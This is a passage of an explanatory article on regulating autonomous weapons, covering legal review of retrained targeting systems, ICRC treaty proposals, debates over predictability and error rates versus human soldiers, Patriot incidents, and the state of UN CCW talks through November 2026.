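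Retraining can change a weapon as much as new hardware can. The *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, December 2025), a draft from the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, asked states to legally review any change that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. A new object detector would probably need such a review. Repairs that need a review take longer to reach the drones, so withdrawal has to be possible before the repair arrives.

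### Prohibition or accepted risk

None of these safeguards can rule out a hidden failure, and states disagree about whether to use a weapon despite that risk. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross calls for a two-tier treaty. It would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restrict all others by target, area, duration and scale.

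The legal argument starts from attackers' existing duty to judge beforehand whether an attack would cause excessive harm to civilians. Spoljaric (2024), in *Statement by ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric to the Vienna Conference*, asks how they can do so without knowing exactly what the weapon will strike, where, or when.

It is hard to decide how much unpredictability is too much. Nobody knows where a particular artillery shell will land, but gunners know how widely shells scatter. If a drone mislabelled 3 buses in 100,000 looks, its makers could claim the same kind of knowledge. Unlike the scatter of shells, however, the drone's error rate can rise if an opponent finds a marking that confuses it, and one picture could make a hundred such drones fail in the same way. The text that states were considering in August 2026 would have banned the use of a weapon where its effects "cannot be anticipated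 and limited" as the law requires, and would have required targeting functions to be "adequately" predictable and reliable. Two governments could apply those words to the same drone and reach opposite conclusions.

Supporters of fielding these weapons reply that a ban or a delay also leads to deaths. Despite his criticisms, Hawley accepts highly automated defence against a mass missile attack, because human operators could not keep up. In 2003 Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or casualties among coalition forces. An army may reasonably accept a small risk of a terrible error from such a weapon. The argument is weaker for the truck-hunting drone, which can usually wait or leave a truck alone.

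People also make such errors. In the same campaign, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site. Suppose a soldier mistakes a bus for a truck once in 1,000 looks, and the drone does so 3 times in 100,000. The drone seems over 30 times better, but it loses that advantage if more than about one look in 1,000 on its route falls in the cone, at close range and in a low sun. Soldiers are also less likely to make such mistakes in a hundred places within a minute. A fair comparison would use the same missions for both, count errors that happen together, and include a soldier assisted by software as a third option.

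The Red Cross responds to claims of greater precision by pointing to widespread devastation in today's most technologically advanced wars. This devastation is a reason to doubt those claims, but it does not show how much of the harm is due to autonomy rather than the choices of the governments fighting those wars.

The United States has objected to the idea of control itself. Its delegation, quoted by Firlej and Taeihagh, argued that an operator who reflexively approves every strike exercises little judgment, and that people can also exercise judgment through automation. The Patriot cases support the point about reflexive approval. They give less support to the point about automation, because the people who wrote Patriot's rules had not anticipated the conditions in which it fired on friendly aircraft.

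### Where the UN talks stood in November 2026

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus. At a consultation in January 2026, some participants complained that agreed wording on predictability and reliability had disappeared from the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The wording was back in the draft by August. The expert group adopted its non-binding final report in early September. Campaigners said states had weakened the text in the last hours, Reuters reported in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. A UN transcript shows that Turkey stated for the record that the agreed elements created no new legal obligations.

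The convention's review conference, which ended on 21 November, gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The conference's president said the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

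The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty, which 163 states had called for in a UN General Assembly committee in October. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that a binding instrument was still possible. Any party to the convention can block such an instrument, so some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to start a process outside the convention.
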